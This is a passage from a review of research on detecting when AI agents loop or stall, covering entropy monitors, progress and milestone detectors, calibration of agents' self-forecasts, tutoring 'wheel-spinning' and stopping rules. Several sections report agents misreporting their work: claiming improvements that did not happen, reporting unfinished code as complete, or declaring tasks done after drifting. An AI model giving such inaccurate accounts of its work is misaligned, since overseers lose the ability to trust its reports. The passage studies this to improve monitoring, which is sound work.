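and the result is in bits. Suppose the last eight calls include two each of opening a file, searching, editing and testing. Each type has a share of 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 bit, so the entropy is 2 bits. Four edits and four tests give 1 bit, and eight tests give zero. The detector raises an alarm when entropy falls below a threshold, or well below its level earlier in the run.

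The result depends on what counts as the same action. If the four edits all differ and the detector counts each as its own type, each has a share of 1/8 and contributes 3/8 of a bit. The tests contribute 1/2 bit, so the total is 2 bits again. An agent that keeps editing the wrong file would then look as varied as one searching widely.

*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, calculates entropy from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes an action one piece of a word at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one option, even if the agent has never taken that action before. Duan and colleagues found that this entropy began departing from its normal pattern tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started repeating itself.

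To turn the decline into a warning, the paper uses a Mann–Whitney U test to compare a window of recent entropy values with values from runs that did not loop. The test ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. The paper also tries two interventions. *Adaptive temperature* makes the model's choice of words more random, and *summarisation* replaces the agent's history with a shorter account. Summarising might help because a model that keeps reading its own past attempts can get stuck repeating them.

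| Model | Loop rate without intervention | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature prevented more loops than summarisation, but Duan and colleagues prefer summarisation because it better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Most of Klear's loops remained under either method, so an early warning is useful only if there is an effective response to it.

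*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar early sign before a model starts to repeat itself in its written reasoning. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected the sign, on average, more than 40 sentences before the repetition began. This monitor needs access to the model's internals and the one Duan and colleagues describe needs the word probabilities, but a company that uses someone else's model may have neither.

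Low entropy can also mean that a model has found the right approach and become confident. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this problem in the training of agents, where an agent may collapse into repeating one action for the rest of its training. Entropy also fell in healthy training runs, in one case just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The paper's rule for warning of a collapse therefore requires a second signal. The rule detected all three collapses it was tested on and raised at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs, although these are small numbers.

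High entropy can also be a bad sign. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses a sudden rise in the entropy of tool calls to detect "meltdown", its term for an agent's behaviour becoming incoherent. Its description of meltdown includes looping over the same calls, which would normally lower entropy, so the measure could miss some meltdowns. In the joint testing exercise, raising Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool messages by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%.

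### Measuring progress

A detector can track an agent's progress instead of its actions. This requires a number that should improve as the task nears completion, such as how many tests still fail. The detector raises an alarm when the best value so far has not improved for *n* steps. The same test fails throughout the calendar agent's run, so with *n* = 10 the alarm comes at step 11, however varied the edits are.

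Someone has to design such a measure for each kind of task, and it can still mislead. It can miss progress, since an agent may need 15 steps of reading to understand a difficult bug, and no test result changes during those steps. It can also improve while the agent follows an approach that won't solve the problem, as in the matchstick problem III = III + III.

In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a more general progress detector. Their Milestone Monitor reads the task description and the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and predicts whether the latest step has completed a meaningful part of the task, such as reaching the section of a report where the user wants a table. A stronger model can then check the screen to confirm whether the agent has reached the milestone.

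Of the steps the monitor identified as milestones, 59.4% were correct (its *precision*), and it found 64.9% of all milestones (its *recall*). Both scores treat GPT-5.2's labels as correct. When GPT-5.2 labelled the same data again, it agreed only moderately with its first labels, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a milestone.

### Labels from a language model

Language models can also judge directly whether an agent is stuck. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete trajectories and asked it to list the steps at which the agent was in an error loop or had failed to make meaningful progress for several steps. They did this five times per trajectory. They labeled a step as stuck if at least three answers listed it and as not stuck if none did, and discarded steps that one or two answers listed.

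With labels from 300 trajectories, they trained a much smaller model that reads only the current step and up to five earlier ones. It can score how likely the agent is to be stuck at every step. On held-out data from one agent, it reached 91.0% precision, 92.0% recall and 93.9% accuracy. These figures imply that about 36% of the test steps were labeled stuck, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the others.

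The examples include impasses that a rule that flags identical calls would miss. In one, an agent trying to buy an add-on for a video game opens an irrelevant menu, presses Escape, then clicks elsewhere on the page, making no progress with the purchase. In another, an agent writes that it has been clicking on cell A4 of a spreadsheet without success and needs a different approach. It then tries A5, and alternates between the two cells without entering any data.

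The high scores partly reflect how Wei and colleagues built the test. They discarded disputed steps, which removed many of the difficult cases. GPT-5.2 could also use later steps to judge earlier ones, which a detector cannot do during a run. Above all, the scores measure agreement with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 mistakes slow but sensible work for an impasse, the small model will learn the same mistake.

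### Loops that are visible in the code

Some loops come from the software around the model, and developers can look for those before any agent runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an *infinite agentic loop* as a path in the software that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agent actions with no effective limit. In one program they examined, a planner requests a plan from a model and repeats the request whenever the reply is malformed, with no limit on attempts. In another, an assistant that receives an empty reply adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and retries, so the input grows with each retry.

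Hou and colleagues built a tool that traces such paths and checks whether a limit covers them. A limit in the wrong place does not help. For example, a cap on the turns inside one model call does not stop an outer loop from starting new calls. The tool also filters out normally harmless loops, such as those that fetch successive pages of results.

They applied it to 6,549 agent projects. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model then removed those it classified as harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. Without the language model's filter, 272 of the 340 candidates would have been false alarms.

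A confirmed case shows that the software could run without end, though it may never have done so. The search deliberately leaves out agents that get stuck for reasons not visible in the code. The calendar agent's software would pass the check because its harness limits it to 40 steps, even though the agent wastes nearly all of them.

### How often an alarm is right

When real cases are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Let *b* be the share of runs that loop, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of non-looping runs that it flags. Its precision is then

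precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Take a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs, it would do as follows:

| Share of runs that loop | Loops caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 261 | 36 | 88% |
| 12% | 108 | 44 | 71% |
| 3% | 27 | 49 | 36% |

The shares of stuck runs in the first two rows are close to the shares of runs that the rule flagged for Model E and Model F, though the true shares may differ. The detector is the same in every row. Precision measured on a weak agent that often loops will therefore be too high for a stronger agent that rarely does.

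Checking every step makes a false alarm more likely over the course of a run. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and these chances are independent, it will raise at least one in about 87% of healthy 40-step runs. Errors probably cluster in the same stretches of a run, which would lower that figure. Developers can require the signal to persist for several steps before the detector raises an alarm, but it then takes longer to flag real impasses.

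The precision a detector needs depends on what happens after an alarm. A mistaken reminder only adds a few lines of text, but ending a run by mistake can throw away hours of work, so Fan and colleagues set a higher threshold for ending a run than for a reminder. In Wei and colleagues' system, a false alarm only hands the task to a larger model for a while. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, a small model with Kimi K2.5 as its backup solved 58.2% of tasks at about 5 cents each, compared with 60.1% at about 13 cents each for Kimi K2.5 alone.

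### What the actions leave out

Agents sometimes repeat an action because they are waiting. An agent that starts a long build has to check occasionally whether it has finished, and every check except the last gives the same result. In the harness of Fan and colleagues, the fifth identical check would trigger a reminder that the agent is not making progress. Eight identical failures would end the run, even if a server was refusing connections only because it was still starting up. Recording the time between calls would help, because eight attempts over ten minutes are more reasonable than eight in ten seconds. A monitor that responds to evidence about the obstacle, such as a message that the server is still starting, would be better still.

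Other agents make no progress even though they never repeat themselves. Wei and colleagues describe a "silent semantic drift", in which an agent opens the wrong page or changes the wrong setting and then continues sensibly from there. In many failed runs of the small models they studied, the agent ended by declaring the task done. Each action in such a run can look reasonable, and someone has to compare the result with the user's request to find the mistake.

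Counting loops also gives too favourable a picture of agents that give up. In the joint testing exercise, Model F repeated itself much less than Model E, but it abandoned about 40% of its failed baseline runs, compared with under 10% for Model E. Model E was far more likely to continue until it reached its text limit. On the harder set of puzzles, it did so in about 81% of failed runs, and doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate. Model E still tended to solve more puzzles overall, despite looping more.

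It is unclear from the log whether Model F was wrong to give up. A keyword search found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 40% of its failed runs on the easier puzzles, compared with 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues say that the affected puzzles could still be solved in other ways. In some runs, Model F began repeating itself before it gave up, so a single run can count as both looping and giving up.

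In one run that the exercise classed as stagnant reasoning, the agent wrote at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its calls. It wrote the same thing at turn 72, apparently because its request to give up had not worked either. The similarity rule correctly detected the repetition, but the agent had already recognised that it was stuck and was trying to stop.

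## Whether agents know when they have stopped making progress

A detector based only on actions can show that an agent is repeating itself, but not whether the agent knows it is. The obvious way to find out is to ask the agent during the run. Psychologists have asked people a similar question since the 1980s, and their results suggest how to interpret an agent's answers.

### Feeling warm

Feeling-of-warmth ratings record how close people feel to solving a problem, from cold (far) to hot (close). In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) had students mark their warmth on a short line every 15 seconds. Warmth tended to rise gradually before a correct answer to an algebra problem, but on insight problems it rose much less until the answer came. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60. The question is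 when the lake was half covered, and a solver may feel no closer to the answer until they realise that it was on day 59.

A feeling of getting closer to the answer can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, this feeling grew more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones.

Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, compared solutions that people reported came with an "Aha!" experience with those that did not. Their 36 participants had to find a word that combines with three others, as "horse" does with "power", "shoe" and "radish". About every five seconds, they rated their "warmth", or how close they felt to a solution, from 0 to 4. Over the last three ratings before a solution, warmth rose by an average of 2.59 points with an "Aha!" and 1.43 without. These averages cover only a minority of the correct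 solutions, because most came too quickly for three ratings. An earlier study using magic tricks found no such difference.

Average warmth stayed between 0 and 1 on puzzles that people never solved. A person who is about to have an insight may feel just as cold, so a cold rating is a poor reason to give up, though it does justify checking whether the current approach is working.

### Asking an agent

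A harness can collect ratings from an agent by adding a question to the model's input every few steps. The question's wording matters because an agent can be making no progress and still have good reason to expect success. Halfway through its run, the calendar agent could reasonably answer that its last five steps had achieved nothing, but that it would probably still fix the fault because it had 20 steps left and other files to open.

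Researchers often ask for the chance of success, because they can check that answer when the run ends. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ideal answer as

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

where cₜ is the agent's confidence at step t, hₜ is everything it has seen so far, and Y is 1 if it eventually solves the task. The paper prefers this to asking whether the latest step was correct, because a long task usually has many routes to a solution.

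Agents have so far been poor at recognizing when they have stopped making progress. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents stated their confidence with each tool call. Their stated confidence predicted failure poorly early in a run and became much more informative only near the end. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. One model showed the same pattern when the researchers collected its confidence in two other ways, including a separate question after each step.

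Agents do not always judge their chances of success more accurately as they gain experience of a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), an agent running on a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% even after finishing, when the true rate was 22%.

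### Scoring the answers

Suppose an experimenter stops an agent at 100 checkpoints and asks whether it is still making progress. Because the experimenter planted the obstacles, they know that the agent was stuck at 50 of these points and progressing at the other 50. The *hit rate*, the equivalent of a detector's recall, is the share of stuck points at which the agent reports no progress. The false-alarm rate is the share of progressing points at which it does the same. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and communications and psychologists then adapted to study perception, combines the two rates:

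d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the agent reports being stuck equally often whether it is stuck or not. Two imaginary agents show why both rates are needed:

| | "No progress" when stuck | "No progress" when progressing | d′ |
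|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 |
| Agent B | 43 of 50 (86%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | 1.08 − (−0.47) = 1.55 |

Agent B reports many more of its impasses because it is more inclined to say that it is stuck, but it is hardly any better at telling an impasse from progress. The formula assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width during impasses and during progress, which may not hold for agents. Checkpoints from the same run also tend to resemble each other, so 100 checkpoints from five runs provide much less information than 100 from separate runs.

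If the forecasts are percentages, the experimenter can also measure *calibration*, meaning whether tasks given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. Calibration differs from the ability to tell good runs from bad ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-monitoring, calls that ability *sensitivity*. If 31% of runs succeed, an agent that always answers 31% is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

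The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts forecasts into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success in each group. At the halfway point in *Last Step Matters*, this error was 46 percentage points, the same as the gap between overall confidence and success. The two figures can match only if forecasts were too high in practically every group. Lowering every forecast by 46 points would correct the average, but it would not help identify the runs that were going to fail.

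Some studies reduce the forecasts an agent makes during a run to one number. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tries the last forecast, the average, and the lowest, which it includes because one bad step can ruin a run that otherwise looked fine. None of these numbers shows when the agent's confidence fell, which someone would need to know to interrupt an impasse early.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that scoring an agent's forecasts from all steps together mixes foresight with task difficulty and how far the run has gone. An agent could score well by giving low ratings late in long runs, without noticing anything about its own approach. A fairer test compares runs of the same task at the same step. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) partly does this by comparing progress estimates from successful and failed runs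 step by step. Small models' estimates differed between successful and failed runs by less than two percentage points without the paper's training method, and by 6 to 32 points with it.

Metcalfe and Wiebe compared students' own predictions of which problems they would solve with predictions based only on how many students had solved each one. On insight problems, the correlation with a student's actual results was 0.77 for the group's success rates and 0.08 for the student's own ranking. On algebra problems, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.40. The same baseline would suit agents, because an agent's forecast adds something only if it predicts the agent's results better than other agents' success rates on the same task do.

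### Judging progress on a sign-up page

Final success is only a rough guide to whether an agent is making progress at a given moment. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) measured progress after every change. Their agent edited a website to increase sign-ups from simulated visitors. Sign-ups depended on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of sign-up steps, and whether the page had a clear button to start the process. The agent knew none of these rules and could not access the simulator.

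Each run had six cycles. In each cycle, the agent changed the site and explained why, and an evaluator then decided whether to keep the change or restore the previous version. Park and Choi tested three evaluators, keeping the agent, its tools and the number of cycles the same. The first evaluator simply trusted the agent's claim. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts, but did not see the sign-ups. The third accepted a change only if the simulator showed more sign-ups. Each evaluator was used in three runs, for a total of 54 cycles.

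| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes with no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured change was zero or negative. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. Its next three changes added an email box, a customer's testimonial and a line about the site's popularity, and sign-ups fell to 91. Trusting the agent's claims meant keeping all six changes.

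The stronger model was more critical, but it made mistakes in both directions. It accepted 40% of the changes that brought no gain and 63% of the real improvements. These rates correspond to 4 of 10 and 5 of 8 changes. If rejecting a change counts as reporting no progress, its hit rate was 60% and its false-alarm rate 37.5%, so

d′ = z(60%) − z(37.5%) = 0.25 − (−0.32) = 0.57

The agent never reported a lack of progress, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both zero, and z is undefined at zero. The usual correction adds half a report to each count and one cycle to each total, which gives a d′ very close to zero.

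The stronger model's score depends heavily on individual cycles. In one cycle, the model rejected the removal of a verification step because that would allow unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted the removal as an improvement, but a business might well agree with the rejection. If that change counted as harmful, the model's d′ would rise from 0.57 to about 0.9.

Park and Choi then tried a control task in which the evaluator had all the information it needed. The page had to meet five listed requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model made no errors on this task. It had failed on the first task because the files and edits contained no information about how visitors would respond, so reading them more carefully would not have helped.

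The agent's own claims did not improve in the same way. On the control task, half of the changes accepted on its word still brought no gain, because it kept polishing pages that already met every requirement. The agent could have checked the list of requirements, so this is better evidence of poor self-monitoring than the 54 claims from the first task. On that task, it often could not tell that a change had done harm, and an agent told to raise sign-ups will naturally say that each edit should raise them.

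Outside feedback can help even when it isn't detailed. The final average was 110 when the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted its change, and 113 when it was given the number of sign-ups.

The study was a pilot with one agent model, two tasks and three runs per condition. How often plausible edits did harm depended on how Park and Choi built the simulator. They also changed their main measure after drafting the study plan. The original measure counted only changes of exactly zero and would have given all three evaluators an error rate of 0% on the sign-up task. The simulator's perfect score follows from its acceptance rule. The pilot is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the difference between evaluators than for its size.

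Park and Choi also describe a real web service that ran an agent for 61 cycles over six weeks. The agent judged its own work, and a cycle counted as a success if it produced a new way of analysing the situation. All 57 evaluated cycles passed, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent once recognised that nothing was improving, but it carried on because that observation could itself count as new analysis. After the developers tied success to outside results, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. The case had no comparison group, so it only illustrates the problem.

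### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Even if agents often fail to notice trouble, making them notice it may not be most of the solution. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this from 2,518 runs of software engineering, terminal work and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Language models then read what the agent wrote afterwards and judged whether it ever acknowledged going wrong.

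Among runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent did not solve the task in 69.5%. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When it did acknowledge the mistake, it usually did so only after an error message. It caught the mistake unprompted in about one run in seven.

Agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. In software engineering, 76% of each group solved the task. In terminal work, 18% of the agents that noticed solved it, compared with 16% of those that did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of work to feedback. A failing test can lead a coding agent back to the right solution even if its reasoning never mentions the mistake.

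Combining the two kinds of work would make noticing a mistake look harmful. In software engineering, agents noticed about 24% of first mistakes. Suppose they noticed 75% in terminal work, and that there were 100 runs of each kind. Across all 200 runs, agents would recover in about 32% of the runs where they noticed the mistake, compared with 61% of the runs where they did not. This difference would arise only because agents noticed more often in terminal work, where recovery was rare.

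The comparison does not show that noticing a mistake is useless, because agents may be more likely to notice serious mistakes, which are harder to repair. The measure also counts an agent that noticed immediately the same as one that noticed just before it ran out of steps. Rahman and colleagues present these results as directional because the samples are smaller than in their main analyses.

A first mistake is also different from an impasse, because an agent can make a mistake and still move towards the goal, or get stuck without any single bad decision. About 43% of the failed runs had no identifiable first mistake, so the comparison leaves out many runs that went wrong gradually.

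### Right answers that models discard

A model can also fail to recognise that it has found the solution. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 201 Japanese children's riddles, many of which depend on puns or on splitting a written character into parts. On 120 of them, people averaged 52.9%, while reasoning models averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored within the margin of error for the human average.

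Mizumoto and colleagues studied four models with usable reasoning logs, looking for cases where a model gave a wrong answer after the correct one had appeared in its log. They call this *verification failure*.

| Model | Riddles solved | Right answer in log, wrong answer given | Share of wrong answers | Share of right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 48 | 31% | 53% |
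| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 29 | 9 | 5% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61 | 35 | 25% | 36% |
| Grok 4 | 72 | 48 | 39% | 40% |

The published rates, in the fourth column, range from 5% to 39%. They depend partly on how often a model produces the right answer, because it cannot discard an answer it never produced. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the number of right answers discarded by the number of riddles that the model either solved or had the right answer to in its log. With this adjustment, DeepSeek-R1 does worst and Gemini's lead shrinks.

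Mizumoto and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound, because their search for exact wording would miss a correct idea expressed differently. The search could also overcount, since a short answer may appear in a long log by chance or as one of many guesses, without the model ever seriously considering it.

Psychologists have a measure that separates solving from self-judgement more carefully. It compares how well a person performs a task with how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Liu and colleagues point out that such measures are hard to apply to open-ended work because they usually need fixed answer formats or an outside judgement of correctness.

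### Not noticing, not saying and not acting

An agent that continues with a failing approach may not have noticed the problem, may have noticed without saying so, or may have said so and carried on. Each of these calls for a different check:

| Failure | What the agent says | What the experimenter should check |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | It is making progress | Whether its own observations showed otherwise |
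| Noticing without saying so | Nothing, or that it is making progress | Whether its actions changed, or its internal activity shows doubt |
| Noticing without acting | It is stuck | Whether it had another approach or a way to stop |

The first two failures can look identical in a log. When a coding agent reports unfinished work as complete, as many did in *Multi-step SWE*, the report alone does not show whether the agent believed it. A silent change of approach suggests that the agent noticed a problem, though there may be another reason for the change. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signals that predict difficulty. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models had such signals but often did not adapt their behaviour to them.

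In other cases, the problem is the agent's estimate of its chances. Barkan and colleagues found that models made roughly rational decisions given the chances of success they stated, but that they overstated those chances. Better forecasts might be enough to improve such an agent, but would do little for one that already says it is stuck and carries on. Rahman and colleagues have a category for agents that recognise trouble without changing approach. However, their two judging models agreed poorly when choosing between such narrow categories, so any estimate of how often this happens would be unreliable.

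An agent's statements are useful evidence of whether it noticed that it had stopped making progress, but they cannot settle the question. If an agent says it is stuck, that is good evidence that it noticed, especially if it then changes its approach. Silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't notice, because the agent may have had no reason to mention its doubts. If experimenters plant an obstacle, they can also measure how long the agent took to act once it had seen enough to recognise the problem.

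Asking an agent whether it is making progress may prompt it to reconsider an approach it would otherwise have continued. The question could therefore help agents escape impasses, but results based on it would overstate how often they notice impasses unprompted. Experimenters can check for this effect by running the same tasks without the question and comparing how soon the agent changes approach.

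## Telling productive persistence from looping

An agent that has failed ten times may be wasting its budget, or its next attempt may succeed. Neither repetition in the log nor the agent's own forecast reliably distinguishes the two cases. A useful place to start is tutoring software, whose developers have tried to solve a similar problem with students who keep practising a skill without learning it.

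### Students who practise without learning

Many maths tutoring programs give a student problems on one skill until the student masters it. Beck and Gong pointed out in 2013 that some students never do. They called this *wheel-spinning*, after a car stuck in mud, and defined it as doing ten practice problems on a skill without mastering it. *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, by Wan and Beck, uses the same definition. Counting each student once per skill, wheel-spinning occurred in 31% of cases in one tutoring program and 38% in another, ASSISTments.

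Wan and Beck looked for a cause of wheel-spinning and found that students with the weakest grasp of a skill's prerequisites were wheel-spinning 50% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the strongest. For example, a student who doesn't understand equivalent fractions will struggle to add a third and a quarter, however many such sums they attempt. But students' results on two randomly chosen skills improved predictions of wheel-spinning about as much as their results on the prerequisites did, so the pattern may partly reflect general ability or diligence.

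A hard skill may take more than ten problems to learn, so Kai, Heffernan and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders*, tried to separate wheel-spinning from *productive persistence*. They called a student in ASSISTments persistent after ten problems in a set. Persistence was productive if the student reached mastery (three correct answers in a row) at the tenth problem or later and passed a one-question test some time afterwards. It was wheel-spinning if the student never reached mastery or failed that test.

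Of 8,948 persistent cases, 2,093 (23%) were productive, and a strict ten-problem limit could have labeled nearly all of those 2,093 unproductive. The true share of productive cases is probably higher, because Kai and colleagues had to drop students who reached mastery but never took the later test, while keeping those who never reached mastery.

They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on what students did in their first ten problems. It used 15 features, including hints requested, wrong answers, and the time between problems. In one of two notable patterns, students asked for no hints on at least one problem but asked for the final hint, which gives away the answer, on two or more of the last eight. Of these cases, 89% were wheel-spinning. In the other pattern, students also asked for no hints on at least one problem, but they rarely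 asked for the final hint and left similar gaps between problems. Of these cases, 78% were wheel-spinning, which is hardly informative because the rate among all persistent students was 77%.

The same base rate explains why the model's precision stayed above 75% even at 100% recall. Labelling every persistent student as wheel-spinning would do as well. A more useful measure is how often the model scores a wheel-spinning case higher than a productive one. It did so 68% of the time, and 64% of the time for students it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing.

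### How the verdict depends on the cut-off

*Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared two definitions of wheel-spinning on the same students. The first counted students as wheel-spinning if they didn't get three correct answers in a row within ten steps. The second used a statistical model that predicts whether a student will get the next step right. It counted students as wheel-spinning if their latest answer, right or wrong, hardly changed that prediction and their predicted chance of success was still too low for mastery.

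In one set of algebra data, 6.6% of cases met the first definition and 24.2% met the second. Across three data sets, only 14%, 22% and 42% of the cases that met at least one definition met both. A student who starts badly and then improves may meet only one of them.

Reported accuracy also depends on the definition. The table gives figures for Zhang and colleagues' best detector after four steps, and for an earlier detector that *Ineffective Learning Behaviors and Their Psychological Mechanisms among Adolescents in Online Learning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes in its review.

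| What the detector had to predict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No three correct answers in a row within ten steps | 77% | 64% |
| Predictions settle before the student reaches mastery | 91% | 81% |
| Human coders judge that the student is wheel-spinning | 25% | 79% |

The second row looks best, but the detector and the definition both rely heavily on how often the student answers correctly. A detector that used only the share of correct answers did nearly as well, with 94% precision and 77% recall.

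The cutoff of ten is also partly an accident of software design, since ASSISTments makes students take a break after ten problems in a day. Palaoag, Rodrigo and colleagues (2016) studied a physics game in *Wheel-Spinning in a Game-Based Learning Environment for Physics*. Among students who had made eight attempts at a level or spent 160 seconds on it, about 30–40% never completed the level. Persistence made both success and wheel-spinning more likely, as one would expect, because a student who quits early has little chance to succeed or wheel-spin.

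### When another attempt stops paying

A cut-off can instead come from what another attempt costs and what it is likely to gain. Suppose a task is solvable with probability π, and each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with chance p, whatever happened before. A solvable task produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, while an unsolvable one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is solvable after n failures is

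q = π(1 − p)ⁿ / [π(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − π]

The next attempt succeeds with probability q × p. If a solution is worth W times the cost of one attempt, trying again pays as long as

q × p × W > 1

If π = 0.8, p = 0.1 and W = 20, the first attempt returns on average 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 times the resources it uses. After 13 failures, q is 50.4% and another attempt is barely worthwhile, with an average return of 1.01. After 14, q is 47.8% and the return is 0.96. Further failures can only lower the return, so the agent should stop.

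The agent should stop even though the task has a 48% chance of being solvable. Out of 100 such tasks, an agent following the rule would solve about 62 and give up on 38, of which 18 were solvable. Counting those 18 as premature stops would penalise the agent for stopping at the right time.

The stopping point moves with the value of success:

| Value of a solution, in attempts | Stop after | Remaining chance that the task is solvable |
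|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 failures | 66% |
| 20 | 14 failures | 48% |
| 50 | 27 failures | 19% |
| 100 | 35 failures | 9% |
| 200 | 42 failures | 5% |

If the value is below 12.5, even the first attempt isn't worth making. Doubling the value from 100 to 200 justifies only seven more attempts, because each failure cuts the odds that the task is solvable by a tenth, so seven failures roughly halve them.

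In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) apply the same formula to an agent that is missing a detail, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. The agent can search earlier orders, but each failed search makes it less likely that the detail is there. They prove that the agent should never search again after some finite number of failures.

Whether an agent should persist also depends on its alternatives. In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues gave 3,632 people 100 presses each on buttons that gave rewards with unknown probabilities. People could move to a new button without penalty but could never go back. The best strategy is to leave a button as soon as its failures equal its successes, since there are plenty of others to try. People tended to stay too long with poor buttons.

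An agent should therefore sometimes change approach well before it should give up. Suppose a solution is worth 50 attempts, and π is now the chance that the current approach works at all. With no alternative, the agent should stop after 27 failures. If it has a second, unrelated approach with a 40% chance of working and the same p, it should switch after 18 failures.

### Where the rule breaks down

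Real attempts are rarely independent. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. Each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is in the desk but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 33%, while the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left.

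In such a search, looking only one step ahead can be a mistake. If finding the letter is worth opening eight drawers, the expected value of opening the first is only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 drawer openings, so someone following the rule wouldn't start. The whole search is still worthwhile, because its expected value is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 drawer openings and it takes 5.2 on average. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly criticizes one-step rules for agents because they ignore the value of the evidence that continuing may bring.

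A language model that reads its own failed attempts can make new ones that depart from independence in the opposite direction. According to *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents in long sessions first improve faster than a series of fresh samples, then fall behind it. If 14 attempts are the same attempt in different words, they count as a single failure. With the numbers above, the chance that the task is solvable would then be 78%, not 48%, but a fifteenth version of the same attempt would almost certainly fail. The agent should therefore keep working on the task but try a different approach.

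Some failures are more informative than others. Suppose the fourteenth attempt also produces a partial result that is three times as likely if the task is solvable as if it isn't. That result raises q, the probability that the task is solvable, from 48% to 73%, which offsets the effect of about ten failures. A message that the agent lacks permission to open a file could be enough to show, after one attempt, that the agent can't solve the task.

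The stopping point also depends on the prior, π, which agents seldom know. With p = 0.1 and W = 20, an agent that starts with π = 95% should stop after 28 failures, twice as many as one that starts with 80%. One that starts with 50% only breaks even on its first attempt. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) told people the true share of solvable problems before giving them unsolvable ones. People tried for longer when that share was higher and when the puzzle had more possible states to explore. But nobody can give an agent an accurate figure for a new bug. Since agents tend to overestimate their chances, an agent could follow the rule perfectly and still continue far too long.

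### When to look for a new representation

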